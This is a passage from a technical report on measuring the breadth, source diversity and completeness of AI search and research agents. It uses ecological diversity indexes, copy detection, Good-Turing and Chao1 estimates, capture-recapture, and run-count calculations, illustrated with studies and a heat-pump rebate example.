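Selvam and Ghosh held the agent constant. They gave GPT-5.4 the same 100 hard questions with three commercial search services, each set to return up to ten results.

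| | Brave | Tavily | Firecrawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 25 | 25 | 26 |
| Questions for which the first search showed evidence for the right answer | 24 | 12 | 9 |
| Questions for which the agent tried to open a page | 65 | 76 | 81 |
| Searches per question | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.5 |

The scores were nearly identical, but what the agent saw differed greatly between services. Brave's snippets were much longer, which may be why the agent opened fewer pages. The agent got 10 questions right with every one of the three services and 44 right with at least one, so the choice of service affected which questions it could answer. Each setup ran only once per question, so some of this variation may be chance.

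The search tool also affects the numbers in the log. In *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), most of the commercial models made about one to three fewer searches per question when a stronger search tool replaced an older keyword search. In *SAGE* (2026), two agents that used Google both relied most on details of the paper they were looking for. When one of them searched a fixed collection instead, it relied more on links between papers.

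Search tools only partly explain how agents search and what they find. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior*, six agents using the same search tool each found between 52% and 79% of the decisive documents. Pezzuti and colleagues found nearly identical patterns of query changes whether agents used a basic or an improved search tool.

A user can separate the two causes by sending the logged queries to a second search engine. If the second engine returns a useful page that the first one missed, such as the city's page on permit fees, the first engine caused at least that omission. If neither returns the page, the agent may have needed a different query. The experiments on dead ends later in the report test other causes.

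### Counting parallel searches

Many agents send several queries at once or divide the work among sub-agents. In the donated data, ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek sent queries in parallel, while Claude sent them one at a time. Counting search rounds instead of queries can greatly change a comparison. In the *Diagnosing Search Behavior* study, gpt-oss-120b sent 1.6 times as many queries as GLM 5.1 but took three times as many rounds, because GLM 5.1 sent nearly two queries per round.

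Parallel queries also have no meaningful order. Suppose one sub-agent searches for the utility's rebate and then its income limit, while another searches for the federal tax credit and then its deadline. If the log sorts the queries by time, they may alternate between the two topics, and all three moves look like pivots. If it lists one sub-agent's queries after the other's, the same run has two narrowing moves and one pivot. This could affect Ning and colleagues' figures, since 56% of the gaps between queries in their sessions were ten seconds or less, and some of those queries were probably parallel.

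*SearchAtlas* (2026) represents the queries as a graph instead of a sequence. It links an earlier query to a later one if the earlier results visibly helped to form the later query, so a query can have links to several earlier and later ones. A language model decides which earlier evidence supported each query, so the links can be wrong. Logging which sub-agent sent each query, and which step started that sub-agent, gives a simpler version of the graph that doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

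When a run uses several sub-agents, it is best to measure query movement within each sub-agent's own sequence and to count distinct pages across the whole run. If three sub-agents each return 20 pages, and eight pages appear on all three lists with no other overlap, the run has returned 60 results but only 44 distinct pages.

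## Measuring the diversity of sources

A run that returns 44 distinct pages may still produce a report that depends on one or two sources. The agent may cite one website far more often than the others, or the websites may all repeat the same press release. Counting links would not reveal either problem. To measure source diversity, a user has to decide which links count as separate sources, which is the harder step, and then calculate how evenly the report draws on them.

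### The effective number of sources

Ecologists face the same problem with forests. Two forests can each have ten tree species, but the forest where a single species makes up most of the trees is less diverse. Ecologists therefore calculate an effective number of species, which is the number of equally common species that would give the same diversity.

For a report, let n be the number of sources and pᵢ the share of all citations that go to source i. The effective number of sources has three common forms:

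- Plain count = n
- Exponential of Shannon entropy = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)
- Inverse Simpson index = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

Suppose a report has 20 citations to ten domains. If it cites each domain twice, every share is 0.1 and all three measures give 10. If it cites one domain 11 times and the other nine once each, the first domain's share is 0.55 and each of the others has a share of 0.05. The entropy is then 1.68, and Σ pᵢ² is 0.3025 + 0.0225, or 0.325.

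| Measure | Two citations each | One domain with 11, nine with 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 10 | 10 |
| Exponential of Shannon entropy | 10 | 5.3 |
| Inverse Simpson index | 10 | 3.1 |

*Beyond species-area curves* (2026) describes the sum in the Simpson index as the probability that two individuals picked at random belong to the same species. For two citations picked at random from the report (allowing the same one twice), the probability that they come from the same domain is 10% in the even case and 32.5% in the uneven one. Economists use the same sum, called the Herfindahl index, to measure how far a few firms dominate a market.

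The measures differ in how much weight they give to rarely cited sources. If the uneven report gains five more domains with one citation each, the plain count rises by 5, the Shannon measure by 3.4 and the Simpson measure by 1.6. All three are Hill numbers, a family of measures in which a higher order gives less weight to rare types. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) explains that at infinite order only the most common type matters. At that order, the uneven report would have an effective number of 1/0.55, or 1.8.

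Some studies report the entropy itself, which is harder to interpret. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026) cites a 2006 paper by Jost on this point. Ten equally cited domains have an entropy of 2.3 and twenty have 3.0, so doubling the number of domains raises the entropy by only 30%. The exponential of the entropy doubles, from 10 to 20.

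For most reports, the plain count and the inverse Simpson index together are enough. A large gap between them means that a few sources dominate. None of the measures can exceed the number of citations, so comparisons are fairest between reports with similar numbers of citations.

### What counts as one source

The result depends heavily on the unit. Suppose a heat-pump report has 12 links, each to a different page:

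- three pages on the utility's website
- two installers' blogs that quote the utility's press release
- five newspapers that printed the same wire story about the state programme, three of them with the same owner
- the state energy agency's page about that programme
- a consumer group's ratings of local installers, with a warning that some households' bills rise

| Unit | Plain count | Inverse Simpson |
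|---|---|---|
| Page (URL) | 12 | 12.0 |
| Website (domain) | 10 | 8.0 |
| Owner | 8 | 6.0 |
| Original source of the information | 4 | 2.8 |
| Source type (official, news, installer, consumer group) | 4 | 3.1 |
| Facet | 3 | 2.3 |
| Viewpoint (favourable or critical) | 2 | 1.2 |
| Language | 1 | 1.0 |

To check whether a fact has independent confirmation, a user should count original sources. For a disputed question, the number of viewpoints matters more. The row for facets measures breadth and shows that the report has no source on the tax credit or permits.

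AI search platforms can disproportionately cite websites owned by their parent companies. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) put the same 120 questions to ten platforms in March 2026. Baidu's Wenxin gave 24.4% of its citations to domains that Baidu owns, nearly 14 times those domains' share on other platforms. ByteDance's Doubao gave 25.9% to ByteDance's domains. The platforms also differed in the language of their sources. The questions were split about evenly between Chinese and English, but 96% of the domains Qwen cited had Chinese titles, while 76% of those ChatGPT cited had English titles.

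Counting domains can also make sources look less diverse than they are. PubMed Central, an archive of medical papers, is one domain that hosts the work of thousands of research teams. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that AI search engines cited more than a thousand of its pages. Counting those pages as one source would be as misleading as counting five copies of a wire story as five sources.

### How copies inflate the count

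Copying is common in news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-identical text and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true figure is probably higher, because the sample contained only about 28% of the collection and missed many matching articles.

They labelled 150 of the matched pairs by the reason for the match. In 52 pairs both outlets had printed the same agency story, in 40 they belonged to the same media group, and in 22 one had licensed the text from elsewhere. Only eight pairs came from a shared press release, but the method misses articles that reword one, so press releases may matter more than this count suggests. Another 27 matches were errors, all caused by shared text such as login notices.

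A correct answer with several citations can have just one source behind it. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 runs of Tencent's search assistant, Yuanbao, in which the answer had passed an automatic correctness check. They traced each citation to its "evidence root", the origin of the information. In 27 runs, the main claim had no valid citation or only one source. The other 229 runs cited several sources for it, but in 85 of them (37%), no two sources had independent roots. These figures are for one product.

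Copies can mislead the agent as well as the reader. Metales and colleagues gave language models false claims about invented people. The small model phi4 accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76%, a change small enough to be chance. When a note told Gemini 2.5 Pro that the copies were all one source, it rejected every claim, including the true ones, when it should have counted the copies as one report. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better.

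### Merging dependent sources

Two pages can be independent on one claim and dependent on another, so it is best to merge them claim by claim, starting with the claims that matter most to the decision.

1. List every cited page that supports the claim, and merge duplicate addresses for the same page.
2. Remove menus, login notices and other standard text, then merge pages whose remaining text is nearly identical.
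3. Trace each page to the origin of the claim, using agency credits, phrases such as "according to", links and quotations. Merge pages with the same origin.
4. Look for shared mistakes or odd details, such as the same outdated rebate amount.
5. Keep a page separate if its author gathered evidence independently, for example by applying for the rebate.
6. Where the origin is unclear, calculate the effective number twice, once with the doubtful pages merged and once with them separate.

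In the 12-link report, the five newspapers may have relied on the state agency's announcement. If so, they and the agency count as one source, and the effective number of original sources falls from 2.8 to 2.3. If the wire reporter checked the programme independently, the number stays at 2.8.

Shared mistakes help detect copying because two accurate sources will often agree without copying. *Data Fusion* (2015) reasons that copying is more likely when two sources share many false values. But the absence of shared mistakes does little to show that sources are independent. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that the test is ineffective when sites copy from a good source. It would therefore be ineffective for sites that copy a utility's correct press release.

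Software can handle the second step but not much of the third. Metales and colleagues' text-matching method found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that a language model had reworded. They also compared names, numbers and quotations, and treated a later article as a copy if less than 40% of these were new. This caught between 81% and 91% of the reworded articles and wrongly flagged only one of 100 independent reports. But it detected just 17% of cases in which real journalists had worked from the same source, because journalists usually add names and figures of their own. A person, or a model that can follow links, still has to read the pages behind the most important claims.

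### Dominance within a report

Super Research is a benchmark of 300 expert-written questions, some of which need more than 100 searches and 1,000 web pages. Dong, You and colleagues (2026), in *Super Research*, report two indicators of "citation health" separately from the overall score. Source dominance measures how unevenly a report spreads its citations across its n sources:

Dominance = 100 × (1 − H / log n)

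H is the Shannon entropy, with the logarithm in the same base. Narrative monopolization measures how much of the text a single source runs through. If the report has K sections and source i appears in kᵢ of them, then

Monopolization = 100 × the largest kᵢ / K

For both, lower is better. The systems marked with an asterisk ran in a common set-up with the same search tool.

| System | Dominance | Monopolization |
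|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet* | 2.1 | 65.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1* | 2.9 | 55.1 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 4.9 | 39.7 |
| o3 Deep Research | 5.7 | 32.3 |
| o4-mini Deep Research | 7.4 | 36.5 |
| Sonar Deep Research | 8.3 | 42.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 9.3 | 43.1 |
| MiniMax M2.1* | 10.5 | 44.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B* | 57.5 | 62.7 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, has the best score for dominance and the worst for monopolization. Dong and colleagues explain that it cited few sources and reused them throughout the report. The dominance formula divides by log n, so it measures only evenness. A report that cites two sources ten times each gets a perfect score of 0, with an effective number of sources of only 2. The uneven report with ten domains gets a worse score, 27, even though its effective number of sources is higher by both the Shannon and Simpson measures.

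A report's dominance score D is not very informative without n, the number of sources the report cites. With both, readers can recover the Shannon measure, which equals n to the power (1 − D/100). A score of 4.9 corresponds to about 4.6 effective sources if the report cites five and about 41 if it cites 50.

Monopolization depends on how the report is divided. With only two sections, it can't be below 50. A high value may also be appropriate, since a report on one law should probably cite that law in every section.

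### One-sided answers and unused links

An answer can spread its citations evenly and still favour one viewpoint. In August 2025, *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues) tested public AI search and research tools with 168 debate questions worded to favour one side, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" It counted an answer as one-sided unless it included statements on both sides of the debate.

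They also measured the share of listed sources that the text never cited and the share that were necessary. A source is necessary if it belongs to the smallest set of sources that supports every statement the full list supports.

| Research tool | Sources listed | One-sided answers | Listed but uncited | Necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 18 | 55% | 0% | 88% |
| You.com ARI | 199 | 0% | 0% | 43% |
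| You.com deep research | 57 | 63% | 66% | 63% |
| Perplexity deep research | 8 | 63% | 58% | 6% |
| Gemini deep research | 33 | 80% | 15% | 33% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 4 | 95% | 33% | 31% |

Ordinary AI search had a similar range, from 49% one-sided answers for Bing to 90% for GPT-4.5. You.com's ARI, which listed by far the most sources, gave no one-sided answers. Among the other tools, however, those that listed more sources did not consistently give fewer one-sided answers. Gemini listed nearly twice as many sources as GPT-5 but was one-sided more often. The wording of the questions probably had a large effect, since an agent that accepts the user's premise may search widely and still collect evidence for only one side.

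The test for one-sidedness is also lenient, because a single opposing sentence is enough to pass. A low share of necessary sources is clearly bad when the sources don't support the statements, as with Perplexity, whose sources supported almost none of them. But a second, independent source for the rebate amount would also count as unnecessary, even though a careful user would want it. The merging procedure can separate such useful confirmation from repetition. A language model judged whether each source supported each statement, and it agreed only moderately with human annotators (a correlation of 0.62), so small differences in the table mean little.

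### Concentration compared with ordinary search

AI search engines can cite fewer domains than ordinary search engines in a single answer, yet spread their citations more evenly across many answers. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* compared the two on about 56,000 queries in the summer of 2025. An AI answer cited 3.4 domains on average, while a page of ordinary results listed 7.3. But across all queries, every AI engine had a lower Gini index than Google and Bing, so its citations were spread more evenly. (The index is 0 when every domain gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 when a few domains get nearly all of them.) The difference was statistically significant against both search engines only for Gemini and Grok.

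The two results are compatible because sources can be diverse across many answers even when each answer has few. If ten people each get an answer with two sources, and no source appears twice, the pooled effective number of sources is 20, but each person has seen only two. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) found a similar pattern in the links that US households followed, where visits from ChatGPT were less concentrated than visits from Google when pooled across households, but not within individual households. Pooled figures describe an AI system's effect on websites, but the user of one report needs the figure for that report.

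More recent audits have measured AI systems without comparing them to an ordinary search engine. In Liu and colleagues' test, the share of citations going to a platform's 20 most-cited domains ranged from 20.5% for DeepSeek to 70.8% for Wenxin. In *Synthetic Sources?*, the top 25 domains received 16% of citations from Copilot and 28% to 32% from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) covered four commercial topics between January and March 2026 and found an average Gini index of 0.715, with Google's AI Mode the most concentrated and Perplexity the least. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found an index of 0.895 for Baidu and 0.500 for Google, both in Chinese, so language alone does not explain Baidu's concentration.

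These indexes can't be compared between studies because they depend on the questions and on how many domains appear only once. The Gini index has the same weakness as the dominance score, since two equally cited sources give 0. Nearly all of these figures come from short AI search answers, so they are weak evidence about research agents that run dozens of queries.

Many of the pages that AI systems cite rank very low in ordinary search, or not at all. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that more than 40% of the links in Google's AI Overviews were not among the top 100 ordinary results for the same query. The cited sites also tended to be less popular. This may widen the range of sources users see, but an obscure site may be run by either a specialist or a content farm.

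### Does rewarding diversity bring in weak sources?

An agent rewarded for a high effective number can raise it by citing anything new. *Synthetic Sources?* lists five domains whose cited pages, 194 in total, were all AI-generated. Each of these domains would add one to a domain count. Longer lists of sources can also lower precision, as they did in *TaxoBench*. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias*, the AI engines drew on a wider range of domains, but their sources were not more credible.

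Agents may also fail to use varied material once they have it. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) took the passages that six research agents had retrieved and grouped them by meaning. Several of the agents neglected more of the important material when it was more varied. They also found signs of a bias in favour of repetition. Among the most relevant groups, agents ignored 84% of the small ones and 74% of the large ones. Part of that gap may be an artefact, because a group counted as used if the agent drew on any passage in it, which is more likely for a large group.

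This objection is a good reason not to reward raw diversity, but it does not apply to diversity among sources that are good enough to use. The user can set a minimum for relevance and reliability before the run, calculate the effective number only for pages that meet it, and report how many pages did not, so that the six AI-generated pages add nothing to the effective number. For the question about today's rebate amount, an effective number of 1 is fine if the only source is the utility.

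The reliability test can remove a viewpoint along with the weak pages. If only official pages qualify, a report on whether heat pumps lower bills may leave out every critic. For disputed questions, it is safer to look for the most reliable sources on each side.

The effective number should also be calculated for each of the three stages of the trace, because a figure for citations alone doesn't show where variety was lost. The earlier heat-pump run might give the following figures, based on invented but plausible domains.

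| Stage | Pages | Domains | Effective domains (inverse Simpson) | Usable pages | Usable domains | Effective usable domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surfaced | 48 | 28 | 13.7 | 16 | 10 | 6.4 |
| Opened | 9 | 5 | 3.5 | 7 | 3 | 2.3 |
| Cited | 7 | 4 | 2.6 | 5 | 2 | 1.5 |

Usable pages are those that passed the test for relevance and reliability. Some decline in the number of domains is inevitable, since nine opened pages can't come from more than nine domains. But the search returned ten usable domains and the agent opened pages from only three, so most of the loss came from its choice of what to read, which better queries would not have fixed. The drop from three usable domains to two is reasonable, because the agent left out the state programme, whose funding had run out. If the searches had returned only three usable domains, the user would need to examine the queries and the search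 engine instead.

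## Estimating what the search has missed

Diversity measures describe only the sources that a search returned, but the facts in those sources can help estimate how many facts the search missed. If nearly every new page repeats what the agent already has, few facts are probably left, but if most of the facts found appear on only one page each, there are probably many more. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many species a survey has missed.

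### Discovery curves

A discovery curve plots the cumulative number of distinct items found against effort. The items can be facts, pages, domains or rebate programmes, and the effort can be pages read, searches or whole runs. The curve's slope is the marginal yield of the search as a whole. In the *ITER* runs, the average curve rises from 10 pages after one search to 17.6 after two and 24.2 after three.

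Within one run, the curve's shape depends on the order of the agent's queries. If the agent spends ten searches on the utility's rebate and then turns to the federal tax credit, the curve flattens and then rises again. A user who saw only the first ten searches might think the topic was nearly exhausted.

A curve across runs plots the combined number of distinct items found against the number of runs of the same prompt. The order of the runs is arbitrary, so it is best to average the curve over many random orders.

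### How many facts are left

Two estimates from ecology need only a count of how often each fact appeared. Call each appearance of a fact on a page the agent read a sighting, and let

- n = the total number of sightings
- S = the number of distinct facts
- f₁ = the number of facts with exactly one sighting (singletons)
- f₂ = the number of facts with exactly two sightings (doubletons)

The estimates are then

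- Good-Turing coverage = 1 − f₁/n
- Chao1 estimate of the total number of facts = S + f₁² / (2f₂)

Suppose the agent's pages mention 30 distinct facts about heat-pump rebates a total of 60 times. Twelve facts appear once, six appear twice and twelve appear three times. Coverage is 1 − 12/60, or 80%. The estimated total is 30 + 144/12, or 42 facts, so at least 12 are probably still missing.

Alan Turing developed the idea behind the first formula while breaking German codes. Coverage is the share of all potential sightings that belong to facts the agent already has, so the other 20% is the chance that the next sighting is a new fact. This estimate comes from the 12 singletons among the 60 sightings, whose facts appear in none of the other 59. If the sightings came in random order, the last one had a 12 in 60 chance of being new, and the next one should have about the same chance. *Estimating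 Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) applies this formula to repeated outputs from a language model.

The second formula follows from the first with one more assumption, as Chao, Chiu and colleagues (2017) explain in *Deciphering the enigma of undetected species, phylogenetic, and functional diversity*. The missing facts together account for about 20% of potential sightings. By Turing's method, each singleton accounts for about 1.7% on average. A missing fact should be no more common than a singleton, so it takes at least 20/1.7, or about 12, missing facts to make up the 20%. If they are rarer than the singletons, there are more of them. This is why 42 is a minimum. (The full formula multiplies the second term by (n − 1)/n, which gives 41.8.)

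The agent has found at most 30 of 42 facts, or 71%. Coverage is higher, at 80%, because common facts account for most of the sightings. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which uses the method to estimate how much of a musical repertoire a collection lacks, also treats the share found as an upper limit.

The estimate of 42 is also imprecise, with a standard error of about 9. The 95% confidence interval that Chao and Colwell (2017) recommend in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* runs from 33 to 75. They also show how to calculate the extra effort needed to reach a target. In the example, finding 90% of the 42 facts would take about 60 more sightings, which doubles the work, and finding all 42 would take about 300. Forecasts that extend so far beyond the original sample are risky. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) notes that a standard method for predicting new finds can become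 unstable once the extra sample is larger than the original one.

Small counting errors can greatly change the estimate. Suppose three of the six doubletons were worded differently on their two pages, and the software recorded each as two separate facts. There would then be 33 facts, 18 singletons and 3 doubletons, and the estimate would rise from 42 to 87. In biology, errors in reading DNA similarly distort the number of singletons, and *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* proposes a way to estimate the true number. For a research agent, the singletons are worth checking by hand. Copied articles make the estimate too low. If five newspapers print one wire story, a fact that only the wire reporter found has five sightings and no longer counts as a singleton. Merging dependent sources before counting prevents this.

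For repeated runs, Chao and Colwell describe a version called Chao2, which counts how many runs each fact appeared in. With R runs, Q₁ facts that appeared in only one run and Q₂ that appeared in exactly two, the estimated total is

S + ((R − 1)/R) × Q₁² / (2Q₂)

A fact that one report mentions six times counts as appearing in one run, so repetition within a report does not make the search look more complete.

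### Estimating the total from two searches

With only two searches, the capture-recapture method uses their overlap. Biologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and later check how many of a second catch have marks. If the first search found a items, the second found b, and m items appear in both, the estimated total is

N = a × b / m

If half of what the second search found was already in the first, the first search probably found about half of everything.

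*Use of the capture-recapture technique* (Spoor, Airey and colleagues, 1996) tested the method on two searches for clinical trials in ten years of the journal *Diabetic Medicine*, one through Medline and one by hand. The method estimated a total of 160 trials, with a 95% confidence interval of 158 to 164, so the two searches together had missed about two. The conditions were unusually good because the searches overlapped heavily and missed articles for different reasons. The hand searcher missed some through human error, while the Medline search missed some because of poor indexing. *The capture–mark–recapture technique can be used as a stopping rule* applied a related estimate to searches of four medical databases to decide when reviewers can stop looking.

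The estimate becomes unstable when the overlap is tiny. With no shared items, the simple formula divides by zero, so Spoor and colleagues recommend Chapman's correction for small samples:

N = (a + 1)(b + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Suppose each of two runs cites 79 URLs.

| Shared URLs | Estimated total | Estimate with one fewer shared |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 155 | 159 |
| 10 | 581 | 639 |
| 2 | 2,132 | 3,199 |
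| 1 | 3,199 | 6,399 |

Losing one shared URL hardly changes the estimate when the two runs share 40, but doubles it when they share only one. In that case the standard error is about 1,800, and an ordinary 95% interval would start below zero. The user can conclude only that the two runs drew on a large pool of pages.

### Ten reports from one prompt

The last two rows are close to what a commercial agent produced. For *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) ran the same open-ended cybersecurity prompt ten times on a preview version of Google's research agent. The reports cited a median of 79 distinct URLs and mentioned a median of 162 distinct entities, such as companies, hacker groups and software products.

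Across all 45 pairs of reports, the median Jaccard index was 0.12 for entities and just over 0.01 for cited URLs, so a typical pair shared only one or two URLs. The reports also rarely cited the same URL for the same entity, with four such matches out of 678 in a typical pair.

Most of the discovery curves were still rising almost linearly at the tenth run. The exceptions were hacker groups and geopolitical actors, where the agent was probably drawing on a short list of well-known names. The reports shared almost no security products, targeted software or attack techniques. A user who wanted the main hacker groups could therefore stop after a few runs, while one who wanted every relevant product would need far more than ten.

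The entity figures also show that capture-recapture can give a precise but wrong estimate. Two reports with 162 entities each and an overlap of 0.12 share about 35 entities, so Chapman's formula estimates a total of 737, with a standard error of only about 95. But if there were 737 entities, all equally easy to find, ten runs would have found about 92% of them, and the tenth would have added only about 17. The curves would have flattened visibly, but most did not. A few famous names probably account for much of the overlap, while many obscure ones appear once each, so the true total is probably much larger.

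The study covers one agent, one prompt and one subject, so its figures may not hold for other agents or questions. It used only the reports, so it could not show whether the runs retrieved different pages or retrieved the same pages and cited different subsets of them. Two different URLs can support the same claim, so the URL figure can overstate how much the evidence changed. Language models extracted and merged the entities, and spot checks found some inconsistencies.

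Changes to the web during the test could also have reduced the overlap, but probably not by much. For *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026), who works for a company in the field, repeatedly queried three AI search engines, sometimes at ten-minute intervals. The cited pages themselves stayed largely the same while the citations changed, so most of the variation came from the engines.

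### Where runs diverge

Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026) investigated the causes in *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*. They ran an open agent ten times on each of 20 questions, with a search service designed to return the same results for the same query. They first removed the randomness from the model's choice of words, then restored it for one task (writing queries, summarizing results or drawing conclusions) at one step of the run and measured how much the final reports differed. On their scale, 0 means the runs agree completely and 1 means they have nothing in common.

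Randomness at the first step had the largest effect. Citations differed by 0.50 on average with moderate randomness at the first step, and by 0.31 with the same amount at the third. An early difference changes what the agent reads, which affects every later query. Of the three tasks, drawing conclusions contributed most to the variation.

On average, findings varied more (0.76) than citations (0.44), the reverse of Pykälä and Kaski's result. These figures convert to Jaccard overlaps of roughly 0.14 for findings and 0.39 for citations. The overlap for findings is close to Pykälä and Kaski's 0.12 for entities, so the two studies differ mainly on citations. The tasks may explain this difference, since Zhai and colleagues' questions had definite answers and their reports cited only six or seven pages. An agent writing an open-ended report with 79 citations has far more room to choose different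 pages.

Zhai and colleagues then tried to reduce the variation on 20 harder questions. They made the agent write its summaries and reasoning in a fixed format, and had it draft its early queries several times and keep only those the drafts had in common. Together, these changes cut average variation from 0.69 to 0.47, and accuracy rose from 24% to 36%. With only 20 questions, the gain in accuracy is uncertain.

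More consistent runs do not necessarily find more of what exists. If ten runs all start with the same agreed queries, their discovery curve will flatten sooner and the estimate of what is missing will fall, even if the agent has found nothing extra.

### When a flat curve is misleading

A flat curve can mean that the agent has exhausted the topic or that it keeps asking the same kind of question. These cases look the same in the estimates, which cover only what the agent's search method can find.

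Suppose the agent in the earlier example keeps querying only about rebates until it has found all 42 facts at least twice. There are then no singletons, so estimated coverage is 100% and the estimated total is 42. The estimates leave out facts about permits, wiring and contractors' licences because those queries had no chance of finding them, and facts that are never found don't affect f₁ or f₂. More runs limited to rebates would make the estimated total look more certain without making it more accurate.

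*Beyond Parallel Sampling* (Murali, Coelho and colleagues, 2026) reports "anchor collapse" in parallel runs of small open models. When several runs start with nearly the same query, they retrieve overlapping pages, and those pages shape their later queries. One question asked for the number of a NASA award. All four runs packed every name from the question into almost identical first queries and found the same wrong number in a different paper, so their agreement would have looked like confirmation to a user. They used up their budgets without finding the right record.

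The team's remedy was to draft 16 possible first queries at once and start the four runs from those that differed most in wording. The typical distance between first queries rose from about 0.2 to 0.85, on a scale where 0 means the same words and 1 means none in common. Across five sets of questions, the share that Qwen3-8B answered correctly in at least one of four runs rose from 38.6% to 46.0%. Making the model's word choices more random helped less, which suggests that, at least for models of this size, relying on chance to vary the runs is a poor substitute for starting them from different queries.

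In long runs in *Harness-Search* (2026), the later queries of several agents also increasingly resembled their first ones. When a checking step rejected an agent's attempt to stop, the agent searched further and found some relevant documents it had missed.

A good way to test a flat curve is to run queries written by someone who has not seen the agent's queries. Suppose a second person, or a different model, writes queries about installing a heat pump in Sacramento and finds 20 facts, of which 14 are among the agent's 42. Chapman's formula now gives a total of about 59, so the agent missed roughly 17 facts even though its curve was flat at 42. The estimate is probably still too low, since both searches will tend to find the most widely published facts. If all 20 had been among the 42, the flat curve would be much better evidence that the agent had found most of the facts.

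Resending the agent's logged queries to a second search engine tests for another kind of gap, which is facts the first engine doesn't return. If the second engine returned many new facts, that would mean the curve of facts found had flattened because of the first engine's limits.

Using a different agent changes both the queries and the search tool. The revised version of *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (Romanov and Niederer, 2025) covers three runs each of ChatGPT's, Claude's and Gemini's research agents, all given the same request for papers on a prompting technique.

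| Agent | Average overlap between its runs | Distinct papers in three runs | Papers that no other agent cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 31% | 40 | 22 |
| Claude | 23% | 81 | 61 |
| Gemini | 9% | 66 | 53 |

ChatGPT's runs agreed with one another most, so its results would have looked the most complete to someone who used no other agent. But Claude and Gemini together cited 117 papers that ChatGPT never did. Only 3 of the 157 papers appeared in all nine runs. The counts imply that ChatGPT and Claude had 17 papers in common, ChatGPT and Gemini 10, and Claude and Gemini 12. From these overlaps, Chapman's formula gives estimated totals of 186, 249 and 422 papers, respectively. Some of the extra papers may be of little use, and the prompt asked only for "a number of" articles, not all of them.

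The most direct test is to check a search against a list of items already known to be relevant, because this does not depend on overlap between searches. *Searching two or more databases decreased the risk of missing relevant studies* (Ewald, Klerings and colleagues, 2022) tested whether searches of up to three databases would find the studies included in 60 medical reviews. The searches failed to return 265 references that the databases contained. These were older on average than the references the searches found, and 30% of them had no abstract, compared with 11% of the others. Missed items can therefore differ systematically from found ones, and a list of famous examples will make a search look better than it is.

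For the heat pump search, a user could take ten programmes from a printed state directory without showing the list to the agent. If the agent finds eight of them, its estimated recall is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 97%. If it finds 40 out of 50, the interval narrows to between 66% and 90%. The list should not come from the agent's own search engine, because it may then have the same gaps as the agent's results.

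### How many runs a comparison needs

A user who changes an agent's instructions and then sees fewer sources needs to know whether the drop is larger than the ordinary variation between runs. A common approximation is

runs per version = 16 × (s/d)²

where s is the standard deviation between identical runs and d is the drop to detect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports figures for coding agents that match the formula. With a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 9 runs per agent and a 1-point difference takes 36.

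Pykälä and Kaski's ten reports give a rough value of s for breadth. The reports cited between 66 and 101 URLs and mentioned between 139 and 193 entities. Dividing the range of ten values by about 3.1 approximates their standard deviation, so s is roughly 11.4 for URLs and 17.5 for entities.

| Drop to detect | Runs per version, counting URLs | Runs per version, counting entities |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 134 | 75 |
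| 10% | 34 | 19 |
| 20% | 9 | 5 |
| 30% | 4 | 3 |

So comparing one run before a change with one run after can reveal only a very large drop in breadth. Where the table gives fewer than ten runs, adding one or two more is safer, because the formula treats s as known exactly.

The spread depends heavily on the agent and the task. In Zhai and colleagues' experiments, reports cited about 6.5 pages with a standard deviation of about 2.4, so detecting a 20% drop on one question would take about 55 runs per version instead of 9. For benchmark scores, *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) calculates that comparing methods separated by a typical published gap of 3.4 points takes between 5 and 23 runs per method, depending on the benchmark. A user should therefore first measure s by running the unchanged agent several times.

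Spreading the runs over several questions is usually more useful than repeating one question. Three runs of each version on 20 questions make 60 runs per version, and comparing the versions question by question removes the effect of topic difficulty. The result is an average drop, which may hide a large drop on a few questions.

Measuring individual sources takes more data than a simple count does. Even with a sample of 200 queries, Sielinski's 95% interval for one website's share of citations ran from about 5.5% to 12.5%. Overlap figures can also seem to be based on more data than they are. Ten runs make 45 pairs, but each run is in nine of them, so the sample size is still ten.

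The number of sources per run can stay the same while breadth across runs falls. If every run of the new version cites the same 79 URLs, the count per run will show no change, but the discovery curve will be flat from the first run. It is best to compare both measures, using the same number of runs for each version. Chao and Colwell also recommend comparing at equal coverage, because equal numbers of runs can understate a difference. Ten runs may find nearly all the sources a narrow version can reach but only a small share of those a broad one can.

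## Testing what makes agents search narrowly

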